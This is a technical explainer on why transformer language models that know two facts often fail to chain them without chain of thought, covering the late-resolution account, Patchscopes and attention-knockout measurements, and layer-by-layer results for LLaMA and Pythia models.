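# Hopping too late: why language models that know two facts fail to combine them in one pass

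## Two-hop questions and the layers of a transformer

A two-hop query is a question that takes two facts to answer, where the second fact is about the person or thing the first one identifies. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, continue a text one piece at a time. The stock example of a two-hop query in research on these models is the unfinished sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". John Lennon performed "Imagine", and his spouse was Yoko Ono. A language model may correctly complete both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" but still complete the combined sentence with the wrong name.

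A language model processes a sentence through a fixed series of layers. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggest that the model sometimes identifies John Lennon, whom the question never names, only after the layers that could supply his spouse have already run. In those cases, the second fact is stored in layers the model can no longer use during that pass. We call this the late-resolution account.

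Researchers in this area write a fact as a triple, (e, r, e'), where e and e' are entities and r is the relation between them. A two-hop query joins (e1, r1, e2) to (e2, r2, e3). Here the source entity e1 is "Imagine", the bridge entity e2 is John Lennon, and the target entity e3 is Yoko Ono. "Knowing" a fact means only that the model completes the one-fact sentence correctly. Biran and colleagues applied that test to both halves of every failed query they studied, so not knowing one of the facts does not explain the model's failures.

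The failure also depends on the model answering at once. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the same example to point out that models can often get to Yoko Ono if they first write out that the performer was John Lennon. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought. The failures occur in latent reasoning, where the model combines the facts internally without writing anything in between.

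### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. LLaMA 3 8B, one of the models Biran and colleagues examined, has 32 layers, and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

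Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings information to a token from the hidden states of the tokens before it, followed by an MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network), which processes each token separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the token's hidden state, so the hidden state accumulates information from layer to layer. After the top layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token.

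The explanation rests on two restrictions that follow from this design. Information moves only forward through the tokens, so the word "Imagine" can influence the later word "is", but not the reverse. It also moves only up through the layers, so layer 21 and beyond can use what layer 20 computes, but layer 10 cannot use it during the same pass. Balesni and colleagues apply this to two-hop queries. If the performer of "Imagine" is stored in layer 20 and John Lennon's spouse in layer 10, the model finds Lennon too late in the pass to use his name to look up Yoko Ono.

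Writing a word down gets around this, because the word comes back in as a new token at the bottom of the stack. That is a good mechanical reason for chain of thought to help. Once "John Lennon" is on the page, every layer still lies ahead of it. (A few recent designs run their layers more than once before producing a word, which loosens the second restriction.)

The two most important tokens are t1, the last token of the source entity's name (here the end of "Imagine"), and t2, the last token of the whole prompt (here "is"). The words "spouse" and "performer" both come before t1, so the architecture allows a model to do both lookups there. But Biran and colleagues' measurements suggest that the bridge entity appears at t1 and the answer at t2, so information has to pass from t1 to t2.

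### How a model recalls one fact

The usual picture of single-fact recall comes from Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023). Take the prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is". At the token "Lennon", MLP sublayers in the lower and middle layers add learned information about Lennon to the hidden state, a step researchers call enrichment. In higher layers, attention copies the attribute specified by the relation, here Lennon's spouse, to the last token. The layers above turn it into a word. On this view, each fact is stored in a roughly identifiable place, and Balesni and colleagues cite work by Meng's group for the claim that a fact sits mostly in the MLP sublayers of a few neighbouring layers.

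In the two-hop version, the same procedure has to start later. Enrichment of "Lennon" starts with the name in the lowest layers, but the two-hop prompt does not contain the name. The hidden state at "Imagine" first has to become similar to the one for "Lennon", and this may use up some of the layers that would have added his spouse.

Later work complicates this account. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on made-up facts, such as which real actors starred together in an invented film. They then ran the original model, swapping in the fine-tuned weights only at selected tokens. Older methods overwrite a hidden state, including everything earlier layers added to it. Swapping weights leaves that earlier computation intact, so it can distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that only passes it along.

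The models recovered nearly all of what they had learned in training when the new weights were used only at the first actor's name and the last token, and almost nothing when the new weights were used everywhere except those two places. In some cases one of the two places was enough. There are therefore two routes to a newly learned fact. One is enrichment at the name, much as in the older account. The other is recall at the last token, where attention and the MLP sublayers of the final layers can produce the fact even though the hidden state at the name contains no trace of it.

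The second route complicates the late-resolution account, because if the top layers can look up facts on their own, the model may still be able to use a bridge entity that it resolves late. It is unclear how much this weakens the account. Nief and colleagues studied facts learned in a short burst of extra training, always with the entity's name in the prompt, and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Facts from the original training may be stored elsewhere.

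### The account as a condition on layers

Biran and colleagues argue in prose that two different groups of layers must both be able to extract knowledge, and that the layers reached by the second hop may lack the ability. The inequality below is a reconstruction of that argument and does not appear in their paper. Number the layers from 1 at the bottom, and let

- a be the layer after which the hidden state at t1 first contains the bridge entity e2;
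- c be a layer in which attention at t2 takes in information from t1;
- s be a layer that can turn the pair (e2, r2) into e3 at t2.

The model can answer by way of the bridge entity only if it has some c and some s for which

a < c ≤ s.

The first inequality is strict because attention in layer c takes the output of layer c − 1 as input, so the bridge entity must already be in that output. The second allows equality because a layer's MLP sublayer usually runs after its attention. In models that run the two in parallel, s must be greater than c.

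In an invented 32-layer model, only layers 6 to 20 can get from a person to that person's spouse, and attention at "is" draws on "Imagine" in layers 12 to 24. A representation of John Lennon forms at "Imagine" in layer 9, and attention in layer 12 copies it to "is". The MLP sublayer of layer 15 combines it with "spouse" and adds a representation of Yoko Ono to the hidden state. The remaining 17 layers only have to turn that representation into the next word. This order satisfies the condition, since 9 < 12 ≤ 15.

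The lookup fails if the representation of Lennon doesn't form until layer 21, perhaps because the song appeared less often in the training text. Attention in layer 22 still copies it to the position of "is", but only layers 6 to 20 can look up spouses, so layers 22 to 32 can't retrieve the answer. The model instead outputs a name that fits the rest of the sentence. The same model correctly completes "The spouse of John Lennon is", because the name is already in the input and can be processed by layers 6 to 20. The model can therefore recall both facts separately and still answer the combined question incorrectly.

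In that case, the bridge entity forms too late. The condition can also fail in two other ways. Attention may move information too early. If Lennon forms in layer 15 but "is" draws on "Imagine" only in layers 12 to 14, the bridge entity never reaches the token where it is needed. Or the second fact may not be available in late enough layers. Lennon might form in layer 9 and reach "is" in layer 12, but the model can't use it to find the spouse if facts about spouses are available only up to layer 10.

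These faults would leave different traces. If the bridge entity forms too late, it should show up at a higher layer in failed queries than in successful ones. If carrying happens too soon, Lennon should appear at t1 but not at t2. If the second fact is out of reach, the timing at t1 should be the same whether the model succeeds or fails. In a single failed query, it can be impossible to tell whether the bridge came too late or the second fact was in too low a layer, because both fit the same pair of layer numbers. Telling them apart requires a comparison with successful queries. Biran and colleagues also tried a direct repair called back-patching, in which they took a hidden state from a later layer and reran the prompt with that state inserted at an earlier layer.

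Meeting the condition does not guarantee a right answer. The relation r2 also has to reach t2, and the layers above s must not obscure the result. A model might also have the bridge entity in time and not use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work, including that of Biran and colleagues, as finding roughly that higher layers often do not use a bridge entity the model has retrieved correctly. This claim is broader than the late-resolution account, so evidence for it does not necessarily support that account.

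A right answer also doesn't show that the model met the condition. The model may have taken a shortcut that avoids the bridge entity, such as a learned association between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Shortcuts make it difficult to say how well models combine two facts.

### How often the failure happens

Press and colleagues (2023) used the term "compositionality gap" for models' failure to answer two-hop questions whose parts they can answer. Balesni and colleagues tested frontier models on Biran and colleagues' questions and found that the models were more accurate with chain of thought than without it, though the gap may narrow as models grow. They controlled for some shortcuts but still did not trust the scores obtained without chain of thought, because a model might have memorised the answer to the combined question from its training text.

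Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner count in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of facts from the open database Wikidata, using 30 relations such as director, founder and birth year. To block shortcuts, they excluded chains in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked. For each model, they also excluded chains containing any fact the model could not supply when asked for it alone. With written reasoning switched off, recent versions of three open model families, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory. None scored above 12% on chains of four or more hops.

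Balesni and colleagues observe that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, two of them would be in the right order half the time. If order were the only obstacle, two-hop accuracy should then be about 50%, or higher where a model stores a fact in more than one place. The same arithmetic gives one chance in six for three facts and one in 24, about 4%, for four. The measured scores are close to these rough predictions, but this is weak support because almost any theory predicts that longer chains are harder. The lowest two-hop score, 37%, is more informative. It is below the predicted minimum of about 50%, so either facts are not spread evenly or something besides their order causes errors.

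Results vary widely among closed models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required models to answer immediately. He avoided phrases like "17th US president", which appears so often beside Andrew Johnson's name that a model hardly needs a hop to connect the two. He also tried adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

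| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and every model was at or near chance on four. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer at once. When allowed to reason in writing, it got 96.8% of the whole set right, so the questions are not the problem. The Gemini figures call for some caution because Google offers no way to turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt had to get it to answer directly and mark any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimates a chance of slightly under 10% that this seriously inflated its scores.

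Performance on two-hop questions also depends on the choice of facts, so no single failure rate holds in general. On a subset that Greenblatt judged more familiar, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 53%, down from 60%.

When Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number plus somebody's age at death, it was right 89% of the time with filler, against 60% for two facts in sequence. The model can look up both parts of a sum in the same layers, whereas a two-hop question requires it to find the first fact before it can look up the second. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different facts, but the result is in the direction the late-resolution account predicts. The benefit from filler is harder to explain with that account. In an ordinary transformer, every extra token goes through the same number of layers, so filler adds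 no layers for the second lookup when the bridge entity is resolved late. Filler might give attention more positions from which to retrieve the entity, or give the model more room to resolve it early, and in that case lateness was not the whole difficulty.

Supplying the facts in the prompt changes the results a great deal. Detkov and colleagues restated their chains under invented names, mixed in 16 decoy chains, and found that all three models answered every two-hop question correctly. The account has a ready explanation: attention can reach a fact in the prompt from many different layers, so it matters less where the model's own stored facts sit. But some two-hop failures survive this treatment. Given a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections, the same models could name a direct neighbour of a point at least 99% of the time and a point exactly two steps away only 9 to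 40% of the time. (That task is harder than following a chain, since the model must also rule out direct neighbours.)

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case with newly trained models of 8 billion parameters. The prompt listed the birth years of three people. It then introduced three more, indicating each one's birth year only by naming someone on the first list who shared it. The models had to say when one of the new people was born, and none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The prompt contained every fact they needed, so the failure cannot be due to a fact being stored in too low a layer. Some of the difficulty must lie in learning to chain lookups at all.

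OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest scores so far. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...* (Subramani, 2026) compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 hand-written prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each and no reasoning tokens reported for either model. One prompt asked the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then give the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to zero. When the prompt also replaced "the Danube" with a description of it as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city, Astra fell to 20%. Subramani calls the test unsystematic and estimates Astra's limit at about four or five hops and Sol's at two or three.

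Astra, however, may not be an ordinary transformer. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes its likely design as a looped transformer, which can apply the same layers to an input several times before it produces a token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's researchers responded that they had limited how much the model loops. Subramani suspects that looping accounts for much of the improvement, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. He says OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence. If he is right, Astra can run earlier layers again after the bridge entity forms, so its scores are weak evidence of how an ordinary transformer handles a bridge entity that forms late.

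## Finding the layer at which each fact is recalled

Biran and colleagues tried to locate the three steps behind the condition a < c ≤ s, which are forming the bridge entity, carrying it to t2 and looking up the answer. They studied six open models: LLaMA 2 7B and 13B, LLaMA 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B (B stands for billion parameters). This section starts with the queries that the models answered correctly, because a timing fault is hard to recognise without knowing the normal timing.

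### The queries

Biran and colleagues chose their bridge entities from Wikidata, taking those with the most recorded statements within a fixed set of types. For each bridge, they found one fact that leads to it and one that leads away from it, and joined the two with hand-written templates to produce 82,020 two-hop queries. Because the bridges are unusually well documented, the models may resolve them more easily than they would an obscure singer or town.

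Two filters then removed queries that a model could answer by a shortcut. The first deletes the source entity, leaving "The spouse of the performer is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably producing a popular name. The second deletes the first relation, leaving "The spouse of Imagine is", and a correct answer here suggests a direct association between the song and Ono. If a model answered either shortened query correctly, the original query was removed for that model. This removed 13 to 14% of the queries for the LLaMA models, leaving each with between 70,334 and 71,569.

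The filters miss some shortcuts. If a model has memorised the combined fact as a single association that needs both the title and the word "performer", deleting either one breaks the association, so the query passes both filters. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that a model could treat the two relations as one and never recall the bridge. That possibility is one reason to look at the hidden states.

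"Hopping Too Late" uses two samples of queries for each model. The correct sample contains queries where the model answered both the two-hop query and its first half, with up to 100 queries for each type of bridge entity. The incorrect sample contains queries where the model answered both halves separately but failed on the combination, with up to 50 per type. Each LLaMA model had 379 to 656 correct queries and 351 to 595 incorrect ones. These sizes are similar because of the sampling, so they don't measure how often the models fail. Another small difference is that only the incorrect sample required the model to complete the second half, such as "The spouse of John Lennon is", on its own.

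### Putting a hidden state into words

Researchers need some way to tell whether a hidden state encodes John Lennon. The older way is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. It takes the hidden state h from a middle layer and applies the step that the model normally applies only after its top layer:

p = softmax(W h)

W is the matrix that converts a final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "John" has the highest probability, the state is presumably related to someone named John.

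The logit lens works best near the top of the stack, where hidden states are almost ready to be converted into words. In lower layers, its output is often unintelligible. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the lens assumes every layer represents information in the same coordinates, which is not true of the lower layers. The lens also returns only single tokens, and the token "John" does not distinguish John Lennon from any other John.

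*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) proposed having a model describe its own hidden state in ordinary language. Biran and colleagues used this method, also called Patchscopes, as follows.

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state of one token after one layer, for example "Imagine" after layer 9. This is the source layer.
2. Start a second run of the same model on an unrelated prompt. It lists three names, each with a short description, beginning "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung follow in the same format, and the prompt ends with a bare "x".
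3. At some layer of this second run, the target layer, overwrite the hidden state of "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the run continue and generate text. The pattern of the list encourages the model to name and describe whatever the inserted state represents.

If the model writes that John Lennon was an English musician, the bridge entity counts as resolved at layer 9. Biran and colleagues tried each source layer with every target layer and sampled three continuations per pair, which gives each source layer 96 chances in a 32-layer model. They report the first layer to resolve the bridge entity as the lowest source layer with at least one continuation about it.

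Ghandeharioun and colleagues, for example, took the hidden states of the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from different layers of Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer model, and inserted each into a prompt of the same kind. Given the state from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. It described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort when given the layer 4 state, and the title of the Prince of Wales's wife when given the layer 5 state. It first described Diana when given the layer 6 state.

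Vocabulary projection is the special case in which the saved state goes straight into the last layer, so the two methods are directly comparable. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues found two groups of source layers from which they could read the bridge entity at t1, one low in the stack and one high. For the high group, this worked almost only when they inserted the state after the final layer, which amounts to projection. A study that used projection alone would have missed most of the low group and concluded that the bridge entity appears much later than it does. That error would be serious because the question is whether the entity appears late.

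### The readings for correct answers

The table gives the results for the queries that the four LLaMA models answered correctly. Each cell shows how often Patchscopes found the entity at any layer and, for those cases, the average of the first layer at which it did.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at t1 | Target entity at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56.1%, layer 8.9 | 73.4%, layer 16.2 |
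| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49.2%, layer 7.7 | 71.1%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46.4%, layer 8.9 | 74.4%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63.5%, layer 27.1 | 86.7%, layer 30.7 |

LLaMA 2 7B fits the expected order best. The bridge (John Lennon in the example) is readable at t1 ("Imagine") from layer 8.9 on average, and at t2 ("is") from layer 15.3. The answer (Yoko Ono) is readable at t2 from layer 16.2. In all six models, including the two Pythias, the bridge becomes readable at t1 in an earlier layer, on average, than the answer does at t2.

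The last column shows how much Patchscopes misses. The model answered all of these queries correctly, so the hidden state at t2 must have encoded the answer by the top layer. Patchscopes still failed to find it in 13 to 29% of cases, which Biran and colleagues attribute to the approximations involved in decoding a hidden state. The figures for t1 therefore don't show that about half the answers bypassed the bridge entity.

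Such misses have known causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that inserting a state can put the model in conditions unlike its training, where it may distort or lose part of what the state encoded. Strong associations can also override the state. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence about purple broccoli, saved the hidden state at "broccoli" and inserted it into a question asking whether the object was green or purple. The models tended to answer green. Across four models, readings were 12 to 28% less faithful for objects with a strongly expected colour than for others.

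False positives matter more than misses when finding the layer at which a fact is recalled, because a single false hit in a low layer can make an entity seem to appear early. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of fictional people whose attributes had no connection with their names. They then had a copy of the model without this training describe the trained model's hidden states. With Patchscopes, the copy correctly named a person's favourite sport 24% of the time and favourite board game 27%, but never the favourite food. Few sports and board games are common, and the researchers suspect that, with one attempt per target layer, some correct answers came up by chance. When the attributes were invented words, every score fell to zero.

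Random text is more likely to mention "France" than "John Lennon", and some of the bridge entities may be as common as "France". In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same Patchscopes procedure on questions from another collection, MQuAKE, and noticed that states from low layers often led to random text that mentioned countries and cities. For two-hop questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, they first read the bridge at t1 at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at t2 at layer 10.1. After they discarded the 90% of readings least similar to the question, these averages rose to 6.3 and 12.2, so the bridge still appeared at an earlier layer than the answer.

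These averages are well below the 8.9 and 13.5 that Biran and colleagues report for the same model. The questions differ in content and wording, which may explain the gap, but it would be unwise to treat any of these numbers as the layer where a fact "is". The newer Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds to the doubt about low layers. It corrects for the change of coordinates between layers, and its readings are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The bridge entity's average layer in the table lies in or very near that third for all four LLaMA models. (The lens works differently from Patchscopes, though, and the boundary may be elsewhere in LLaMA.)

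A harder problem is that the second run can add information the hidden state never contained. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that moving the state to a new prompt blocks any further information from the old prompt, but doesn't stop the layers after the insertion from adding their own. To test how much these layers can add, Li and colleagues took hidden states from a model that had never encountered their fictional people and had a second model, trained on those people's biographies, describe the states. A faithful description would have scored zero, but Patchscopes produced the right attributes 24 to 50% of the time. The second model evidently identified the name from the hidden state and supplied the attributes from its own training.

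In the two-hop experiments, the model that does the reading has learned who performed "Imagine", because the sampling required it. It might therefore write that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon even if the hidden state encoded only the song. Biran and colleagues counted a continuation only if it was "of" the bridge entity, here Lennon. Strictly applied, this rule excludes a description of the song that merely mentions him. A further check would be to read the token "Imagine" in a sentence unrelated to performers. If Lennon appeared as often and as early there, the reading would reflect what the model associates with the song, regardless of the query.

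At t2, the same problem could make the model seem to compute the answer earlier than it does. Suppose the hidden state at "is" contains Lennon and the relation "spouse" but not yet Yoko Ono. If it is inserted at a low target layer, it passes through nearly all the layers again, and they might complete the lookup. Patchscopes would then decode the answer from a layer where the original run had not yet computed it.

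Biran and colleagues argue that if a model can extract an entity from a hidden state in a separate prompt, it can probably also do so while answering the original query. This is reasonable for a state from layer 9 but assumes too much for one from layer 25. In the separate prompt, the model may use layer 5 to extract the entity, while in the original run it has only layers 26 to 32 left. The argument assumes that those upper layers can do the same work, which is contrary to the late-resolution account.

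### From the song title to the end of the prompt

Only attention can carry information from t1 to t2, so researchers can block attention between them and observe the effect. This technique, called attention knockout, comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied single facts.

In each layer, attention gives every token a score for each token before it and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. Knockout sets t2's score for t1 to minus infinity, so the weight becomes zero and t2 receives nothing directly from t1 in that layer. Geva and colleagues blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. When they blocked the last token's attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer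 dropped by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, had the most effect in lower layers, so the relation reaches the last token before the subject does.

Biran and colleagues blocked seven layers at a time, since the transfer is spread over several. If the model then stopped giving the right answer, they concluded that those layers carried critical information. They also accepted two other signs, which were decoding the bridge entity at t2 with Patchscopes and finding it ranked first when they projected the output of an attention or MLP sublayer at t2 onto the vocabulary. At least one sign appeared in 78 to 97% of correctly answered queries. The first layer with a sign was on average 12.8 of 32 in LLaMA 2 7B, 15.5 of 40 in LLaMA 2 13B, 10.2 of 32 in LLaMA 3 8B and 29.1 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. In all four models, this average lies between the layer for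 the bridge entity at t1 and the layer for the answer at t2.

The high detection rates are weaker evidence than they look, because knockout shows that the answer depends on information from t1 but can't show that this information is about John Lennon. The prompt mentions "Imagine" only once, so any route to the right answer must use information from that token. A model that went straight from the song to Yoko Ono would also fail if that information were blocked. The other two signs are specific to Lennon, but Patchscopes found the bridge at t2 in only 25 to 75% of cases, depending on the model and sample.

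The timing is also coarse, because a seven-layer window cannot identify the particular layer where the transfer happens. In LLaMA 3 70B, the mean layers for the bridge and the answer are only 3.6 layers apart. Using the earliest of three signs further lowers the estimated layer, and blocking a window does not remove information that was already transferred in earlier layers.

Biran and colleagues also projected the sublayer updates to find what produces the final word. In LLaMA 2 13B, the predicted token ranked first in an MLP sublayer's update for 68.5% of correctly answered queries, and this first happened at layer 33.1 of 40 on average. The figures were 48.1% and layer 68.0 of 80 for LLaMA 3 70B, but only 17.6% and layer 27.8 of 32 for LLaMA 3 8B. Attention sublayers did this less often, in 21.9% of queries for the 70B model. Biran and colleagues conclude that MLP sublayers play the larger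 part in promoting the answer. But this promotion happens well after Patchscopes can first read the answer at t2, more than 37 layers later in the 70B model, so it probably has more to do with turning an already recalled answer into a word than with recalling the fact.

### Whether the order amounts to a sequence

Biran and colleagues infer from these results that the model resolves the first hop in its lower layers and then uses the result to resolve the second. The order of the averages is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

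The averages come from different queries. In LLaMA 3 8B, the average of 8.9 covers the 46.4% of queries where Patchscopes found the bridge at t1, and the average of 13.5 covers the 74.4% where it found the answer at t2. The two sets could share as few as 21% of the sampled queries. Liu and colleagues compared the layers query by query in the same model, using 258 two-hop questions where they could read both entities. The answer was readable at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37.2% of them and at the same layer in 5.4%, which leaves 57.4% in the expected order. They found the reversed order even more often in questions with three or four hops.

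Some of the 37% may be noise, because a stray reading in a low layer can easily change a first appearance. Others may be shortcuts, because that study did not use the filters that Biran and colleagues applied to their queries. Even so, a majority of 57% is much weaker evidence than a gap of several layers between two averages.

The order in which the entities become readable at t2 is another difficulty. If attention copies John Lennon to "is" and a later sublayer retrieves his spouse there, the bridge, Lennon, should be readable at t2 before the answer, Ono. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge does come first, but by less than one layer. In LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the answer is on average readable first. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in LLaMA 3 8B, with the answer at layer 10.1 and the bridge at 11.8. In GPT-J, they found the bridge at layer 7.8 and the answer at 8.4, but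 the order reversed when they filtered out the least relevant readings.

The reversal counts against the simplest version of the sequence but doesn't refute it. The enrichment step from single-fact recall could also happen at "Imagine". Once Lennon is represented there, the next few layers may add his spouse, and attention at "is" can then fetch Yoko Ono directly, so Lennon would never need to appear at t2. The model would still depend on the bridge entity, but part of the second lookup would happen at t1, and the layers that matter most would be those just above the point where Lennon first appears there. Alternatively, as described earlier, the Patchscopes run may finish the lookup itself, which would make the answer seem to appear earlier than it does.

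First appearances alone cannot test either explanation, because the layer where an entity is first readable may not be the layer where the model first uses it. Lennon may be readable at "Imagine" from layer 9, while attention may not move information from that token to "is" until layer 14. He may also be readable there only because the model associates him with the song, while it reaches the answer some other way. To show that the model uses the bridge, an experiment would have to change only the bridge, for example by replacing Lennon with another singer in the hidden state at "Imagine" and checking whether the model now names that singer's spouse.

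When the LLaMA models answer correctly, they resolve the bridge entity on average between a fifth and a third of the way up the stack, which leaves 23 of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3 8B. Biran and colleagues also place the first hop in the early layers, and they use "too late" to describe the queries that fail. They report that the bridge tends to appear higher up in those queries, and they suspect that the layers above that point can no longer supply the second fact. The readings from correct answers cannot confirm that suspicion. If LLaMA 3 8B can typically produce Yoko Ono by layer 13.5, then the layers up to there can retrieve that answer, but layers 20 or 25 may be just as able to retrieve it when it isn't already available.

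## What differs when the model gets the question wrong

Biran and colleagues took the same measurements on failed queries as on correct ones, so their figures can be used to check, for each model, whether the bridge entity appears later on failures. In the table, the bridge columns give the share of queries in which Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t1 and the average first layer at which it did. The transfer columns give the average first layer with any sign of information passing from t1 to t2.

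| Model | Layers | Bridge at t1, correct | Bridge at t1, incorrect | Transfer, correct | Transfer, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | layer 12.8 | layer 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | layer 15.5 | layer 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | layer 10.2 | layer 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | layer 29.1 | layer 20.1 |
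| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | layer 11.9 | layer 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | layer 11.2 | layer 9.3 |

### How late the bridge entity appears

The average layer for the bridge is higher on failures in four of the six models, as the late-resolution account predicts, though the delay in LLaMA 2 7B is only 0.2 layers. It is lower in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Outside the 70B model, each average rests on roughly 125 to 275 readings. If the first layer varies from query to query with a standard deviation of five layers, which is a guess, the difference between two of these averages would have a standard error of about half a layer. Three of the six differences are no larger than that. The delay of 3.0 layers in LLaMA 3 8B is much too big to be chance. The delays of 1.3 layers in Pythia 12B and 2.1 in LLaMA 3 70B are probably real but small.

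Even the LLaMA 3 8B average of layer 11.9 for failed queries is ambiguous, because the model could be resolving the bridge a little late in most of them or very late in a few. If it resolved the bridge at layer 8.9 in 85% of failed queries, as it does in successful ones, and at layer 29 in the other 15%, the average would still be 11.9. Lateness would then explain only that 15% of the failures.

The averages also leave out every query in which Patchscopes never found the bridge, either because it never formed or because Patchscopes missed it. On failures, Patchscopes found the bridge at t1 in 41% of queries (LLaMA 2 7B) to 78% (Pythia 6.9B), so in many failures the model had identified John Lennon by some layer and still didn't answer Yoko Ono. The omission matters most for LLaMA 2 7B. Its share of readable bridges drops from 56% to 41% on failures while the average layer hardly changes,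 so its failures seem to come more from a missing bridge than from a late one.

The two samples also contain different questions, which makes them harder to compare. Each type of bridge entity is capped at 50 failed and 100 correct queries, so the 371 failures of LLaMA 3 8B must cover at least eight types, while most of the 379 successes could come from four. If the model resolves countries earlier than people, for example, a different mix of types would separate the averages even if timing had no effect on success. Obscure facts could also separate them, because a model might be slow to identify the performer of a little-known song and also be less able to recall that performer's spouse. The delay would then accompany the failure without causing it. Comparing queries that share a bridge entity would reduce much of this confounding.

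### When information leaves the source entity

The difference looks larger for transfer. In five of the six models, information first passes from t1 to t2 at a lower layer on failures than on correct queries. The gap is 4.7 layers in LLaMA 2 7B and nine in LLaMA 3 70B. In those two models and LLaMA 3 8B, the average transfer layer on failures is even lower than the average bridge layer. Attention at "is" would then draw on the hidden state at "Imagine" before that state encodes Lennon. On correct queries, transfer comes after the bridge in all six models.

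Much of this may come from how Biran and colleagues measured it. On correct queries, they counted attention knockout as a sign of transfer only if the model lost the right answer. Failed queries have no right answer to lose, so there they counted any change in the generated text, which is a much easier condition to meet. Blocking attention in low layers might swap one wrong name for another or just change the wording, and either would count as early transfer. The detection rates are some reason to suspect this. In the three models where transfer seems to precede the bridge, Biran and colleagues also detected transfer in a larger share of failed queries than correct ones, for example 95% against 86% in LLaMA 2 7B. Applying the looser test to the correct queries as well would show how much of the difference remains.

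The content of the early transfer is also unknown. Attention may carry information about the song itself, such as its period or genre, and the model may base a wrong guess on that.

In Biran and colleagues' summary, models that fail resolve entities later but move and extract information earlier. The evidence for earlier extraction is mixed. They recorded the first layer in which a sublayer's update ranks the predicted word top. For MLP sublayers, this layer comes earlier on failures in three models and later in the other three. For attention sublayers, it comes earlier in only two.

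### Which fault each model resembles

Biran and colleagues suggest that a model might run out of layers, move information before resolving it, or have to retrieve the second fact from upper layers that lack it. These faults correspond to the ways the condition a < c ≤ s can fail. Results from the six models don't all suggest the same fault.

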